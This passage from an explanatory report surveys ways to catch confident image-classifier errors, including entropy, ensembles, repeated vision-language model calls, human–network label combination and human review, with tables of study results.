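which is zero if one class has all the probability and largest if every class has the same share. Entropy uses the same softmax probabilities as confidence and can fail in the same way. In Ovadia and colleagues' test, most networks trained on digits gave confident, low-entropy answers to images from a different collection, notMNIST, which shows letters. On ImageNet-O, too, sorting photographs by confidence did not separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones.

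Networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has no class for digits, also labelled photographs of house numbers. Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of all the methods on these photographs, and ensembles gave high entropy as well. But a high temperature also raises the entropy on familiar images, so higher entropy on house numbers does not prove that a network is better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

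Some systems add a separate detector for unfamiliar images, or a "none of the above" class. Ovadia and colleagues left these methods out of their comparison, partly because some need examples of unfamiliar images in advance. This is also a practical weakness, because training on one kind of unfamiliar image may not help with others. Training on noise made the networks tested by Hein and colleagues much less confident on noise, but no less confident on photographs of unfamiliar kinds of object. A detector may also miss an unusual case that looks ordinary, such as a fused kidney in an otherwise normal scan.

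Ensembles detect errors that their members do not share. If three of five networks label a stingray "volcano" at 99% and the other two label it "stingray" at 99%, the average confidence in "volcano" is about 59%, well below a 99% threshold. If all five label it "volcano" at 99%, the average is still 99%. Only 6.1% of the 2014 fooling images received 99% confidence or more from both copies of a network. Averaging two copies would therefore have rejected most of these images at a 99% threshold, though Nguyen and colleagues could also search directly for images that fooled several networks at once.

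Asking the same model again takes less computation than training several, but an ordinary classifier repeats the same calculation and gives the same answer. A vision-language model may choose its words partly at random, so its answers can vary. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, tested whether this variation can be used to detect errors. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8, on tasks that included finding objects in photographs and clicking on the right item in a screenshot.

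Models repeated most of their errors when run again. On four collections of photographs and documents, 76–99% of the objects that a model missed were missing from every repeated answer. In the screenshot tasks, 64–83% of a model's wrong clicks landed in nearly the same place on a second call.

Shi and colleagues then used disagreement between clicks to flag possible errors on 260 screenshot tasks. They compared a model's click with a second click, either from the same model or from the cheaper of the other two models, and set the task aside if the clicks were further apart than 1.5% of the screenshot's longer side.

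| Model | Second click from | Coverage | Error rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | GPT-6.1 | 95.8% | 7.6% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 | 85.8% | 4.0% | 61% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | 91.1% | 12.2% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 | 78.5% | 6.4% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 | Gemini 3.8 | 90.4% | 22.1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 | Sonnet 5.5 | 78.5% | 16.7% | 52% |

A second model caught about two to three and a half times as many errors as a repeated call to the same model, but it also set more tasks aside. For GPT-6.1, the same-model alarm set aside 11 tasks, 4 of them errors, while the alarm based on Gemini 3.8 set aside about 37, 14 of them errors. In both cases, a little over a third of the tasks set aside were errors. When the researchers adjusted the distance so that both alarms set aside about 18 tasks, the second model caught 9 of the 23 errors and the repeated call caught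 6. The second model's advantage is then smaller than the table suggests, and the number of errors is small.

Gemini 3.8 was a useful check on GPT-6.1 even though it made about three times as many errors, because its errors were often in different places. But on 39% of GPT-6.1's wrong clicks, Gemini 3.8 clicked in nearly the same wrong place. Models shared errors much more often when the error was leaving objects out of a list. Of the objects that GPT-6.1 missed three times in a row, one call to another model found only 0.7–9% on three collections of photographs and 18–26% on document pages.

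Shi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why agreement cannot prove an answer correct. If two pictures are identical except that one contains an extra object, and a model reports that object in at most 1% of its calls, then five calls will produce the same kind of output for both pictures at least 95% of the time. A rule that sees only the outputs can therefore accept the correct list for one picture at most five percentage points more often than it accepts the incomplete list for the other. More calls help only slowly if the model almost never reports the object.

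The answers were clicks, counts and lists of objects, so the percentages may differ when a model gives a whole image one label. The experiment still covers much newer models than the research on ensembles, and its results fit the earlier finding that o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave nearly the same wrong counts each time.

### Combining a person's label with a network's

If a second opinion is useful when its errors are different, a person should be a good partner for a network. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), using 4,800 images with varying amounts of noise. People labelled each image and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks labelled the same images, after different amounts of extra training on noisy pictures. The researchers then combined two sets of labels at a time, from two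 people, two networks, or one of each.

On a few images, all six people gave the right label with high confidence while at most one of the five networks was right. On others, at least four networks were right and at most one person was.

The combination relies on a statistical model in which each observer gives every possible label a hidden score. An observer's ability is how far the correct label's score stands above the others on average, measured in units of random variation. Let h be the person's ability, m the network's, and ρ the correlation between their random variations. If ρ is high, an image that misleads one usually misleads the other. When the two have equal amounts of variation, the ability r of the pair is given by

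r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²).

The formula implies that, if the network is the stronger of the two, the pair's gain over the network alone is

r² − m² = (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²).

The gain is never negative, so an ideal combination is at least as good as its better member. It adds nothing when the person's ability is exactly ρ times the network's (h = ρm), or the network's is exactly ρ times the person's (m = ρh). In practice the combination can be worse than this, because someone has to estimate the abilities and the correlation from labelled images.

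Steyvers and colleagues call a person and a network complementary only if together they do better than both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a harder standard than doing better than each member alone. Two people also do better than one, since the more confident person is more likely to be right, so this comparison shows whether combining a person with a network helps more than adding a second person or a second network.

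The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people and 0.65–0.75 between two networks. A person paired with a network was more accurate than two people or two networks in most conditions, especially with a lot of noise. But AlexNet was so much weaker than the other networks that pairing it with a person was not always more accurate than pairing two people.

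The table illustrates the size of the gain when there are only two possible labels and a person and a network are each right 76% of the time. It applies the formula with the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions.

| Who labels the images | Correlation | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person or one network | none | 76.0% |
| Two networks | 0.71 | 77.8% |
| Two people | 0.62 | 78.4% |
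| A person and a network | 0.33 | 80.7% |

With the same correlations, a person paired with a network outperforms both two people and two networks only if the network's ability is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. Below this range, two people do better, and above it, two networks do. The advantage of adding a person by this method should therefore shrink as classifiers become much more accurate than people on noisy images.

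The experiment is more informative about difficult images than about ones that people find easy. A person needs little help from the network to recognize a stingray in a clear photograph, so the problem is getting someone to look at the photograph at all.

### When people see the machine's label first

In this experiment, the researchers combined people's labels with the networks' labels afterwards, so the people did not act as reviewers. A reviewer usually sees the machine's label, and often its confidence, alongside the image, which may change the reviewer's own judgement.

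*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023), a review of this research, notes that many studies have found that people do better with AI advice than without it. In many of these studies, however, the AI was more accurate than the people. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 75%, the person can improve by 15 percentage points by always accepting the AI's answer, without catching any of its errors. The review therefore considers it more convincing when a person with the AI does better than either alone.

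Even that result would not show how often people catch confident errors on easy images. A direct test would use images that a classifier mislabels with high confidence but that people label correctly on their own. Half of a new group of viewers would see the images with the classifier's label and confidence, and the other half would see only the images. If 95% of the viewers who saw only the images named the object correctly, but only 70% of those who saw the wrong label rejected it, the label would have lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points.

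Zhou and Firestone's experiments give some reason to expect a drawback to showing people a network's label. People shown a meaningless pattern and a choice of labels often found a resemblance that fitted the network's label, so a label can help people see something they would not have noticed unprompted. But such a pattern is far more open to interpretation than a clear photograph, so the effect on a photograph of a stingray might be small.

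### The case for a human check

A person checking a model's output can stop a confident error only if they look at the image, would not make the same error, recognise that the model is wrong, and can get somebody to act on it.

The evidence that people and models err on different images is strong. The low correlation that Steyvers and colleagues found agrees with measurements of error consistency on distorted images. But some errors are still shared, and a human check will miss those. When a Florida school went into lockdown over a clarinet, at least one trained analyst had apparently failed to rule out a gun.

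People can also usually recognise the errors on clear images. They could usually count an altered animal's legs when given two seconds, and they can predict which photographs will be hard for a network. But recognition takes time and sometimes training. People often miscounted the legs when given only a fifth of a second, and medical students misread some of the rare anatomy. A reviewer who approves a picture in a second or two may therefore do much worse than the same person would in an experiment.

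The weakest part of the case is the assumption that people check the model's answers. Selective prediction saves work because nobody checks the confident answers, so in the stingray example no one sees the 250 wrong answers above the threshold. If a person does check every answer, errors may be so rare that their attention drifts. Nearly all gun alerts are false, so a reviewer has little reason to expect a real gun. One remedy is to send the reviewer some of the confident answers that a second model disagrees with. This would find more errors than random sampling, but would miss those that both models make.

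Finally, a correct finding helps only if it changes the response. At Kenwood, the police came even though safety staff had already cancelled the alert. A system that withdrew cancelled alerts from every phone might have prevented this.

Human review stops a classifier's error only if someone looks at the image properly, recognises the error and acts on it. If people look properly at half of the images, recognise 95% of the errors in those images, and act on 90% of the errors they recognise, the review stops about 43% of all errors.
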